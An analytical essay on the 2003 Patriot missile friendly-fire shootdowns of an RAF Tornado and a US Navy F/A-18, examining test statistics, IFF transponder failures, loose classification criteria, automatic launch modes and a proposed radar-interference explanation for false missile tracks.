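41,000 sorties × 60 batteries = 2.46 million observations

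Suppose the software misclassifies a friendly aircraft once in every million observations. The expected number of errors is then 2.46, and if the observations are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999999^2,460,000 ≈ 0.91, or 91 per cent

The 2.46 million is an upper bound on the number of times a battery observed a sortie. No battery saw every flight, because each radar searches only an assigned sector and some of the aircraft supporting the campaign were not based in the region. If an average of three batteries saw each sortie, there were 123,000 observations, and the chance of at least one error falls to about 12 per cent. The error rate would have to be about one in 60,000 observations for two errors to be expected. The true number of observations is unknown, so nobody can calculate a reliable error rate from the shootdowns.

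Counting only the shootdowns misses some errors, because Patriot batteries did not always fire at and hit the aircraft they mislabeled. One of the two losses may have begun with a false track. The number of false tracks depends more on how many radars are operating, and for how long, than on how many aircraft they observe.

### What a clean test can prove

Now take the problem from the tester's side. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent. For small error rates, the solution is simple:

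highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n* (with 95 per cent confidence)

To show that the error rate is no higher than one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without an error. At the 1996 test's pace of one aircraft an hour, this would take more than 340 years, even if every aircraft were friendly.

Even if Patriot had correctly classified all 28 friendly presentations in the 1996 plan, the result would have ruled out only error rates above about 10 per cent. A rate just under that limit would mean roughly 4,000 misclassified sorties in a campaign the size of the one in Iraq. Clean results from the live flights therefore would not have shown whether the software was excellent or unusable in crowded airspace.

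### Why the errors were not independent

Both calculations assume that the observations are independent, but a single cause can produce many errors. An aircraft with a dead transponder does not reply to any battery it passes, and a battery with the wrong codes gets no usable Mode 4 reply from any aircraft. When many radars send requests at once, several transponders in the same area may fail to reply.

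Such links between errors can greatly change the wartime figure. Suppose the average error rate is still one in a million, but whenever one battery misclassifies a sortie, all 60 do. The expected number of wrong observations remains 2.46, but they come in batches of 60. The chance of at least one batch in 41,000 sorties is only about 4 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for at least one wrong observation when the errors are independent. The real figure would lie between these extremes. But when the errors are linked, the batteries cannot correct one another, because they all make the same error.

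A large number of trials can give false confidence in a test's results. Suppose a test made three million observations without an error, but every aircraft had a working transponder. The test would show that the software rarely misclassifies aircraft that reply, but not how often it misclassifies aircraft that do not. Now suppose that one sortie in 200 flies with a dead transponder and that the software misclassifies one in 100 of those. In 41,000 sorties, 205 would have dead transponders, and the software would misclassify about two of them. Repeated runs of one simulator scenario can also give false confidence, because they are not independent trials.

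This also means that the testers did not need three million trials to find such a fault. If they had switched off the transponders on 300 varied flights, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error that affects one silent aircraft in 100. That is more flights than the whole 1996 test contained, but an army could fly them over several exercises, and the simulator could have supplied most of them if it had modelled IFF properly. Rare errors are much easier to find by testing a suspected cause than by flying ordinary traffic and waiting, and the exercises had given the Army good reason to suspect IFF.

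### The exercises of 2000 and 2002

Proving that an error is extremely rare is difficult, but this does not excuse the Army, because Patriot had already made such errors in exercises before the war. Boese reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft "on two occasions" in a joint forces field evaluation in March 2000. Another exercise, in April 2002, included "simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces". A spokesperson for US Joint Forces Command made both statements within weeks of the shootdowns in Iraq.

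These incidents are stronger evidence than Hawley's general statement that tracks had been misclassified in operational tests, because they have dates and because Patriot engaged friendly forces. However, the spokesperson did not say whether the software had misclassified the aircraft or the crews had misidentified them, and did not describe the flight paths or any false tracks. The incidents therefore do not establish that either error of 2003 had already occurred.

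The two wrong engagements in the 2000 exercise make a one-in-a-million error rate look much too optimistic. Even if Patriot made 10,000 observations of friendly aircraft in that exercise, which would be a lot, the error rate would be one in 5,000. At that rate, the 123,000 observations in Iraq would have produced about 25 wrong engagements.

Pilots' accounts also suggest that Patriot threatened friendly aircraft more than twice. Trench Art quotes Lambeth, who wrote that "more than a few" aircrews had to manoeuvre hard, release chaff (strips that confuse radar) and call for help after a Patriot radar locked on to them. One F-16 pilot said it happened "on a regular basis". A radar lock does not prove that the software had misclassified the aircraft, because Patriot also tracks aircraft it has classified correctly. The public record contains no count of these encounters.

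## The Tornado shootdown of 22 March 2003

A Patriot missile destroyed the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 at 23:48 UTC on 22 March 2003. In Kuwait it was 02:48 on 23 March, so some accounts give the later date. The pilot was Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main and the navigator was Flight Lieutenant David Williams, both of IX (B) Squadron, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*. They were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the second of a pair of Tornados, part of a larger group of coalition aircraft. They had attacked anti-aircraft sites near Baghdad, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004).

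An RAF Board of Inquiry investigated the loss in parallel with the US Army, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary of its findings on 14 May 2004. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The inquiry took 12 months, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, because the Board was waiting for the defence research company QinetiQ to study the Tornado's IFF equipment. The Board also had difficulty getting US technical data in a format that British systems could use.

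### From the descent to the impact

Before the engines started, the ground crew checked the Tornado's transponder and found it working. When the airmen returned to Kuwaiti airspace after the attack, they ran their own checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. Main then began descending towards the base. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) gives the starting altitude as 23,000 feet.

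A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery had engaged one the day before and that the crew was now monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Tornado appeared on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired because the track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and the rules allowed the battery to defend itself. Neither airman had tried to eject before the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed them both instantly.

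Published accounts disagree about the timing. The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds to illustrate how little time a ballistic missile allows, but the crew's screen showed a different kind of missile. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to impact at three minutes, which would include the Patriot missile's flight. One minute for the decision is the best-supported figure, because the Board had statements from American witnesses.

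The battery's position is also uncertain. The Times places it on the border between Kuwait and Iraq. McCarthy's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), places it at Camp Doha. The Ministry of Defence mentions Camp Doha only as the land commander's headquarters, so McCarthy may have confused the headquarters with the battery's position. Without knowing the position, outsiders cannot reconstruct the angle at which the Tornado approached the radar.

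### How a landing jet met the criteria

Nothing in the Board's account suggests that the Patriot software malfunctioned. The Tornado's flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile once the aircraft began its descent, and its transponder was not transmitting.

According to McCarthy, the criteria were so broad because the Army stationed Patriot batteries in many countries, where they might face missiles with very different flight paths and speeds. The Board thought the criteria "should have been much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". The Ministry of Defence did not publish the limits on speed, height or angle of descent, so readers of its summary cannot work out how much they would have had to change to exclude ZG710. Many anti-radiation missiles fly faster than sound, so a stricter speed limit might have been enough.

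A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that Patriot's targeting was "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria". If so, Patriot probably fired on so few of them because most had other protection. A Mode 4 reply prevented Patriot from classifying an aircraft as a missile. An aircraft whose Mode 4 had failed might still reply in Mode 1, and a battery with good links might learn from its battalion that the aircraft was friendly. ZG710's transponder was silent, and the aircraft was descending towards a battery that had poor links and no Mode 1 codes.

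A test in which every friendly aircraft replied to IFF interrogation would therefore have hidden how loose the flight criteria were. Analysts could still have found the weakness by rerunning the test's recorded tracks of friendly aircraft through the software without the IFF replies and counting how many it classified as missiles.

Testers could also have reproduced the error directly by having a jet fly the same descent with its transponder off. This test could have revealed the wrong classification without a missile being fired or even a Patriot crew being present.

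### Whether the crew could have waited

The Board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. A jet approaching an airfield eventually levels off or turns towards the runway, whereas an anti-radiation missile keeps heading for the radar. The Ministry of Defence does not say how long the crew would have had to wait.

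The reported distance suggests that they had some time to spare. FlightGlobal and the Times both put the Tornado about 16 miles (25 km) from the battery when the missile hit it. Its speed is not public, but suppose it was flying at 450 miles an hour, or 7.5 miles a minute. It would then have needed about two more minutes to reach the battery:

16 miles ÷ 7.5 miles per minute ≈ 2.1 minutes

At that speed, the crew could probably have waited another minute and still hit the target well before it reached the radar. However, a crew that believed it was facing a missile could not assume that the missile would hold that speed. The estimate also depends on a distance missing from the official summary, and BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) instead gives the distance to the air base as 16 miles.

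### The cost of narrower criteria

Narrower criteria would have made Patriot more likely to fail to recognise a real anti-radiation missile. Software that recognised only the missiles Iraq was known to have would have depended on intelligence about Iraq's arsenal. If Iraq had secretly bought another type, or launched a familiar one in an unusual way, the software might have classified it as an aircraft, and the crew would have had no general authority to fire. A hit could have killed soldiers and destroyed the radar, leaving nearby troops without protection from ballistic missiles.

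The added risk from using narrower criteria depends on how many anti-radiation missiles the enemy fires. Suppose the broad criteria recognise 99 per cent of these missiles and the narrow ones recognise 90 per cent. The narrow criteria will then miss about one more missile than the broad ones if the enemy fires ten, and no extra missiles if it fires none.

The Times reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war. Those who prepared the batteries could not have been sure of that in advance, and The Cove notes that Iraq's ability to use piloted aircraft against the coalition was unknown. But with Iraq's aircraft on the ground, the threat already looked small when the crew fired. UPI points out that the system had no Iraq-specific data to show that an anti-radiation missile was unlikely for that reason. On the day of the shootdown, local time, a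 defence analyst in London told Agence France-Presse (Guilbaud 2003) that a coalition radar aircraft would have detected any suspect plane before the Patriot battery did.

The Army could also have kept the broad criteria as a warning but required more evidence before a crew fired. How much evidence is enough depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a track labelled as an anti-radiation missile really is one, *M* the harm if a real missile gets through, and *F* the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If holding fire means that a real missile will hit, firing does less expected harm than holding fire when:

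*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If losing the radar and shooting down a friendly aircraft are equally bad, more than half of anti-radiation missile labels must be correct to justify firing on the label alone. If losing the radar is nine times as bad, more than one in ten must be correct. Probably none of these labels were correct in Iraq. The crew could also have defended the radar by switching it off, which removes the signal that an anti-radiation missile homes on. However, this would have left the battery unable to detect ballistic missiles for a time, and some anti-radiation missiles can continue towards a radar's last known position.

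### Rules, training and trust in the system

The Board listed the classification criteria as one of eight contributory factors. Another was the rules of engagement, which it found were not robust enough to stop a crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft that the software had classified as an anti-radiation missile. According to The Cove, the battery was under "weapons tight", an order that allows a crew to engage only targets identified as hostile. The missile classification was enough to make the target count as hostile.

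A test with working links and transponders could have exposed this weakness only if the testers had deliberately mislabeled a friendly aircraft, which they could have done in a simulator without breaking any equipment. A careful reader of the rules could also have found the weakness by asking what would happen if the label was wrong.

The same kind of simulation could have revealed the problem with training. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but did not focus on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The Ministry of Defence describes this crew as fully trained, while FlightGlobal calls the operators "newly trained" and the Times calls them inexperienced. These descriptions are compatible, since soldiers can complete the required training without ever seeing the software make a mistake. Testers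 could have measured how often crews held fire by showing several of them a false anti-radiation missile and giving them a minute to respond. This test would not have required a failed transponder or a missing data link.

### A battery without the wider air picture

The battery was operating "autonomously", which here refers to its separation from its battalion rather than to automatic mode. It had arrived in Kuwait about a month earlier, according to UPI, but its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery that had proper voice and data links. The Board thought that a better view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

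The Cove reports that the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a fuller picture might have shown the crew that the supposed missile was one of a pair of aircraft. But the battery's own Mode 4 equipment also worked, so if the other Tornado had passed through the area the battery's radar was searching, the crew should already have had a friendly track on a similar route. The Ministry of Defence does not say whether they did.

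In the Board's account, the Tornado's flight profile and missing IFF reply were enough to produce the wrong classification. This does not support FlightGlobal's claim that the battery's isolation caused it. The isolation mattered because it removed a chance to correct the mistake. To learn how a crew would manage in that situation, testers would have had to cut the data link and then present the crew with a misclassified aircraft.

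The Board suspected that the poor links also made it harder for the battery to obtain its Mode 1 codes, which it had not loaded. It concluded that not having the codes made the accident more likely. UPI writes that Patriot should have picked up the Tornado's Mode 1 signal, but it could have done so only if the Tornado was sending one. The Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any IFF interrogation during the mission, and a complete power failure would have disabled both Mode 1 and Mode 4. In that case the codes would not have saved ZG710, though they could have protected an aircraft on which only Mode 4 had failed.

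A test would not have revealed this problem if staff had made sure every battery had its codes before the first flight. An exercise that required an isolated battery to obtain its own codes might have exposed it, even if every transponder worked.

### The silent transponder

The ground crew's check before engine start covered only Mode 4, as the procedures then required. A British unit with Rapier air defence missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and did not report a fault with ZG710. This is weak evidence that the transponder was working, because the unit did not record a good reply either. UPI reports that radar units tracking the strike on Baghdad said the transponder never worked after take-off. ZG710 may therefore have flown to the Baghdad area and most of the way back without sending any reply, while its crew believed the transponder was working.

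The Board ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the transponder off, by accident or on purpose. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation. Investigators discovered that some power failures might not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the failure. The Board also found that the instructions about flying without IFF were misleading.

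Patriot tests with working transponders could not have revealed this fault. A test with a transponder switched off would have shown how Patriot treated an aircraft that did not reply, but not why a Tornado might fail to reply without its crew knowing. Engineers could have found the missing warning on the ground by cutting power to the transponder in different ways and checking what the cockpit displayed.

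### The route back to the base

ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for returning to Ali Al Salem. The Board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if those procedures had accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the likely arcs of their missiles. The Board blamed a breakdown in planning and communication, as well as the routing and airspace control measures.

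An ordinary Patriot test was unlikely to reveal that the system could misclassify an aircraft descending towards a battery as a missile, because testers choose flight paths to suit the test range. A joint exercise using the real approach to an air base could have revealed the problem, even with all the links and transponders working. Planners could also have plotted the approach routes and the batteries on the same map to see which batteries returning aircraft would descend towards, and therefore where misclassification was most likely.

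### The British and American findings

US Central Command, which ran the war, announced its conclusions on the day Britain published its summary. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials said that a failure in the Tornado's transponder had caused Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. The investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and the US authorities had not charged or disciplined anyone.

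The British Board agreed that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and that the transponder had a fault, but it also held the rules and the software criteria partly responsible. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" and named the transponder fault, the rules and the software criteria as contributory factors.

Both accounts can be correct about the transponder, because a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. Narrow enough classification criteria would also have prevented it, even without a reply. If investigators treat the transponder as the cause, the obvious remedy is to repair British aircraft, but Patriot would remain just as likely to misclassify the next friendly aircraft whose transponder failed.

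The Ministry of Defence attributed the loss to "unique circumstances", according to Flight International (2004). The individual circumstances were not unusual, although the exact combination may well have been unique. Aircraft descend whenever they return to base, transponders fail, and equipment arrives late in war. Several of the circumstances were also connected, since the missing communications equipment deprived the battery of the wider air picture and may have kept it from getting the Mode 1 codes. Treating them as independent would make the accident seem less likely than it was.

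The British coroner, Andrew Walker, was more critical than either military inquiry. At the inquest in Oxford in October 2006, he called the deaths "entirely avoidable". He criticised the decision to place an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path and found that its crew had been inadequately trained, BBC News reported. He also blamed "glaring failures" for the Tornado's classification as a missile, according to the Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'*. His finding on training does not contradict Central Command's finding of no negligence, because a crew can follow its training exactly and still be badly prepared.

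Britain's response focused on its own aircraft and procedures. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF question and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every kind of IFF failure. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF also planned to fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007. None of the recommendations the Ministry of Defence published called directly for a change to Patriot's criteria. The Board instead asked that the US investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on the US response.

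## False ballistic missile tracks, the F-16 incident and the F/A-18 shootdown

On 24 March 2003, the day after the loss of the Tornado, the radar of a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a HARM, an anti-radiation missile, at the battery. US Central Command announced the attack a day later, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. A later Fox News article, *Centcom*, gives the date of the attack as 25 March, probably a mix-up with the date of the announcement.

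Central Command said the missile had damaged the radar, while FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that the missile destroyed it. A US defence official told Agence France-Presse that the missile had knocked the radar out, according to Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). The crew escaped injury because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

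The F-16 was looking for Iraqi air defences. According to Trench Art, the Air Force insisted that its pilot did not know the radar belonged to a Patriot, but other airmen were unapologetic. One F-16 pilot said of the Patriot crews, "they're now down one radar".

Nobody has published what the battery's display showed. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), which names no source, says that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and a launcher in automatic mode. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter travelling with Patriot troops, saw the HARM strike as a flash of white light. "We all thought we were under Iraqi mortar attack," he said later, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). So the mortar fire in StrategyPage's account may have been the HARM strike.

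If the crew really had left their consoles, nobody was watching the display. The battery did not launch a missile, so either the software had not classified the F-16 as a target it could engage automatically, or the HARM arrived before the battery could launch.

The F-16's HARM was probably the only anti-radiation missile that threatened a Patriot radar during the war, since Iraq fired none at ground systems, and it hit the radar. The Army had accepted broad classification criteria to protect its radars. Those criteria contributed to the Tornado's loss, and a day later they did not protect this radar. It is unknown whether the software recognised the HARM.

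### False tracks before the invasion

Riggs had joined the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in Kuwait before the war. The rules for embedded journalists prevented him from reporting the battalion's radar problems at the time. A year later, *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) described what he and his camera crew had seen. Friendly aircraft sometimes appeared on the displays as ballistic missiles. More often, the displays showed missiles that did not exist.

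Shortly after Riggs arrived, soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. If they were right, Patriot had mistaken this type of aircraft for a ballistic missile weeks before the same mistake killed a pilot.

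A battery in Jordan also had false missile tracks before the invasion, according to an internal Army briefing on early lessons from the war. The Army put the briefing on its Fort Bliss website by mistake in November 2003, and John Pike, who ran the research organisation GlobalSecurity.org, found and republished it. The briefers wrote that nobody had passed the information to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and that sharing it could have minimised the problem. CBS News also cites an Army report as evidence that the problem extended beyond the battalion Riggs had joined.

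Commanders and soldiers told Riggs they had never seen tracks like these before they operated in Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports about them for higher command. The battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, demanded that a Raytheon representative tell him what was wrong. Raytheon's trainer on the site said he could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

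These observations are the best evidence that the Army's tests and training had missed this fault. An experienced Patriot unit did not recognise it, and the manufacturer's trainer could not produce it on demand. But the Army had found it before the invasion by deploying real radars in Jordan and Kuwait.

The family of Lieutenant Nathan White, the F/A-18 pilot who died in April, later sued Raytheon. The company's lawyers submitted a statement by Daniel Kirby, a Raytheon director who had been an Army officer at Fort Bliss from 2001 to 2005. According to the Arizona Daily Star, Kirby said that before White's death the Army knew of documented cases "in training, test, and/or combat" in which Patriot had misidentified friendly vehicles as enemy targets. An Army spokesman replied that Kirby was referring to a report already made public. Coyle, the former director of operational testing, called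 the statement "much more concrete" than anything he had seen.

Kirby's statement helped his employer, Raytheon, whose defence was that the Army had knowingly accepted Patriot's limits. Because he wrote "and/or", it is unclear whether any of the cases came from a test. The friendly vehicles that he wrote were misidentified could have been aircraft with failed transponders, with no false track involved. The statement supports the view that misidentification was a known problem before the war, but it adds little about ballistic missile tracks.

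### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look" at each target before the system could fire. Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot's record in the 1991 war, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should instead have stood Patriot down until it knew why the system was shooting at aircraft. That would have left the troops in Kuwait and Iraq without protection from ballistic missiles, whereas batteries on standby could still keep watch and fire within seconds.

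The practice had a weakness, because the batteries stayed in automatic mode. The effect of bringing a launcher to ready depends on the mode:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

An officer can therefore order the launchers to ready as a precaution in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the same order starts a launch if the software already has an eligible target. The commanders had added a human decision but tied it to a command that sounds like preparation for firing. When the F/A-18 came within range, crews had used this arrangement for about ten days, and there is no public evidence that anyone had tested it.

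### The loss of Lieutenant White

White, who was 30, flew from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that his last e-mail home described the routes the military had laid out to keep its aircraft from colliding, and that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns. His father told Riggs that the pilots' only warning had been news of the Tornado shootdown. Nobody had told them that Patriot displays were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

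On 2 April, White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier. According to a Central Command summary published in December 2004 and reported by The Washington Post, a Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which accepted the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front detected the aircraft and also mistook it for a missile. Its crew decided that the missile was heading for them and the unit they were defending. Operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile, and the command post ordered two missiles launched.

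Hawley describes the last step differently. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, said "Bring your launchers to ready", wanting the batteries to prepare. They were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten in the rush, and the first available launcher fired.

Riggs had left the battalion by then, but unnamed sources gave him a similar account in 2004. They said an officer at the command post ordered Echo Battery to bring up its launchers, which set off an automatic launch of two missiles. Hawley had read documents from the Army's inquiries, so his version of the order is probably right. If so, Central Command's "ordered" describes the effect of the officer's words rather than their intended meaning, and no one at the command post had yet decided to shoot when the missiles launched.

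According to Riggs's sources, the symbol on Echo's display did not resemble any earlier false track. They said several batteries were tracking the supposed missile, and the system showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's own position. His sources are less reliable on the Tornado. They told him the display had shown it as a cruise missile, and elsewhere in the same article he calls it a ballistic missile. Both descriptions contradict the British Board's findings. But the sources' account of Echo's display agrees with Central Command's summary on the two most important points, that other batteries corroborated the track and that the missile appeared to threaten Echo itself.

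Trench Art reports that White saw the Patriot missile coming and tried to dodge it. Two PAC-3s hit his aircraft, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The wreckage fell into a lake west of Karbala, and searchers recovered White's body ten days later. In the control station, the display indicated that Patriot had destroyed a ballistic missile, and the crew celebrated. Hawley doubts that they knew for certain what they had hit.

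White's companion was also nearly shot down. Riggs's sources said that Alpha Battery's display, about 100 miles to the south, had been showing the other F/A-18 as an unknown aircraft when the symbol suddenly changed to a ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they held fire to study the flight data. They had longer to decide because they were farther back, and a missile traveling at three times the speed of sound takes about two and a half minutes to cover 100 miles.

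### Why agreement between batteries misled the crews

By April the crews had good reason to distrust a single missile symbol. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks. Iraq fired about 15 missiles that Patriot units either engaged or deliberately let pass, so if there were 200 false tracks, only about 7 per cent of the missile tracks (15 of 215) would have been real.

A report from another battery could have greatly improved these odds. Suppose that two batteries both reported every real missile, but only one false track in 100. Among the tracks with two reports, 15 would be real and two false, so a crew that believed them would be right 88 per cent of the time. The operators near Karbala seem to have reasoned roughly this way.

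But the calculation works only if the batteries produce false tracks independently. If one source of interference affected both batteries, and half of the false tracks appeared at both, then 100 false tracks and 15 real ones would have two reports, so a track with two reports would be real only 13 per cent of the time. The operators could not know which case applied, since nobody had explained the false tracks to them.

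The software calculates launch and impact points by extending a track backwards and forwards along a ballistic path. Once it has classified an object as a ballistic missile, it can produce both points from the same faulty measurements, so they were not independent evidence that the missile was real either. This was true even when the impact point was on the battery's own position, which made the track more frightening.

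A coalition radar aircraft was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly at the time. But the Patriot batteries were not connected to that aircraft, the one source that could have contradicted them, so its crew had no quick way to correct them. These facts come from a letter the Navy's command in the region sent in August 2003. Raytheon's lawyers relied on the letter in court, and *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008) sets out their argument.

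### How radars could create a missile

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The Army similarly concluded that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery. Neither explains where the interference came from or why it looked like a missile.

In April 2004 Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had exposed Patriot's poor record against Scud missiles in 1991, proposed a more specific cause. He suggested that Patriot radars placed close together and tracking the same aircraft had picked up one another's signals and turned them into false trajectories.

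A radar finds the distance to an object by timing an echo. It sends out a pulse, waits for the reflection, and multiplies the delay by the speed of light. It then halves the result, because the pulse has travelled both ways:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

This works only if the echo comes from the radar's own pulse. Suppose that batteries A and B are near each other and that both are following a jet 60 km away. A sends a pulse, and B sends one 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) later. B's pulse bounces off the jet and some of it reaches A's antenna. If A mistakes it for a reflection of its own pulse, it measures a delay that is 100 microseconds too long:

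apparent distance ≈ true distance + (speed of light × gap between the pulses ÷ 2)

Light travels 30 km in 100 microseconds, and half of that is 15 km, so A records an object 75 km away. There is a real jet in that direction, but nothing at that distance.

One such echo would be a stray blip, so the ghost must also move to look like a missile. If the gap between the two radars' pulses shrinks by seven microseconds every second, the ghost appears to approach at about 1,050 metres per second, roughly three times the speed of sound. Riggs gives the same figure as the top speed of the Iraqi missiles. An aircraft in ordinary flight can therefore produce a track with a missile's speed. Every false echo comes from the jet, so the ghost changes direction as the jet does.

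The software then has to process a real aircraft and what appears to be a fast object in the same part of the sky. In Postol's account, it associated the false target with the aircraft, and the crews concluded that they were looking at a missile. This would reconcile Central Command's description of a misread aircraft with Hawley's description of a false track. If the F/A-18 was reflecting another battery's pulses, the signals came from the jet, but no object was flying the path shown on the display.

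Postol inferred all this from public reports. He did not have the radar data, which may not exist. Riggs reports that none of the 5th Battalion's data recorders was working and that soldiers had often complained to him about breakdowns and a shortage of spares. Postol told The Register he suspected that the battery that shot down the Tornado had no working recorder either, but he inferred this from the British summary, which does not discuss the recorder. Without recordings, investigators would have had to rely on witnesses and on equipment elsewhere to explain what the Patriot crews saw in the F/A-18 shootdown.

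The explanation fits several observations. The unit first saw the false tracks when it joined many other Patriot batteries in Kuwait. Pike told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. In the lawsuit, Raytheon's lawyers cited a declaration by a witness named Fischetti, apparently the battalion's commander, to argue that the Army had deployed the batteries in a "novel and untried configuration". If the fault required two real radars with a real aircraft between them, Raytheon's trainer could not have reproduced it.

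Other observations fit Postol's mechanism less well. In the example above, B also receives A's pulses, but they arrive 100 microseconds too early by B's clock, so B's ghost appears 15 km too near while A's appears 15 km too far. Pike described something like this when he said that every radar was reporting a separate track. But the operators near Karbala believed that the two batteries had detected the same missile, so the two tracks must have roughly matched. Postol's mechanism could produce matching tracks if the gap between the pulses was small or if both batteries were picking up a third radar, but it does not make a match likely. Central Command also did not publish how far apart the batteries were.

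Sources told Riggs that false missile tracks continued during exercises at Fort Bliss after the war. If so, the tracks could occur without the crowded conditions of Iraq, and a few radars on a training range might have been enough to cause them.

Coyle thought the main fault was in the software. He considered Patriot's radar excellent and suspected that the programmers had not used its data properly. His explanation is compatible with interference, which can produce false echoes that better software might reject, for instance by checking whether a supposed missile always lies in exactly the same direction as an aircraft.

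Neither the Army nor Raytheon answered Postol's argument in detail. Raytheon's spokesman told MIT Technology Review that two of the main shortcomings of 2003, in identifying friendly forces and in crews' knowledge of the wider battle, went beyond Patriot. The Army said it was already making "hardware modifications, software changes" and updates to its tactics. The hardware changes suggest that the Army did not think the problem lay only in software or crews, but in its statement it did not specify the parts or the faults.

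Testers could have checked Postol's idea fairly cheaply with two or more Patriot radars at wartime distances, one cooperative aircraft, and a count of the tracks that matched no real object. The single simulator that the Army used in 2002 could not have revealed the effect, because it fed artificial targets into one battery with no other radar illuminating them. The 1996 field test had three real radars, but the planners had no measure that would have counted false tracks.

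### How a missile sent at nothing hit an aircraft

If no ballistic missile existed, the two PAC-3s should have flown to an empty point in the sky. In Hawley's account, their seekers found the F/A-18 instead because it was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time".

Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because an interceptor sent to a random point over Iraq would almost never have hit a jet. Postol's mechanism makes the hit much less surprising. If White's aircraft was reflecting the signals that created the false track, the track lay in the same direction as the aircraft, so the battery sent its missiles roughly towards both.

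Postol argued that a seeker should search only a limited area around the expected target, but that the missiles had made large course corrections to reach aircraft on paths very different from the expected target's. He concluded that there was "something wrong with the lock-on and homing of the missile". This would be a separate fault from the false track, which would harm no one if the interceptor destroyed itself after finding no target at the expected location.

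The argument depends on how widely the seeker is designed to search, which is secret, and on how far the interceptors turned, which Postol could only estimate. Predictions of a ballistic missile's path are never exact, so a seeker that searched only at the predicted point would miss more real missiles. The Army's live tests put the intended target in front of the seeker. To find this fault, the testers would have had to fire a PAC-3 at a false track with a drone flying nearby.

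### Who was to blame

In the summary it released, Central Command did not accuse the crews of breaking any rules, and its spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Navy made that accusation in the letter of August 2003. As Raytheon's lawyers presented it, the tactical director had apparently failed to "amplify" the track, or call up its detailed flight data, before firing, as special instructions from the coalition's air commander required. After the launch, he and others at the command post apparently failed to confirm the target's identity or notice that it was taking evasive action. They could have ordered the missiles to self-destruct at any time before impact.

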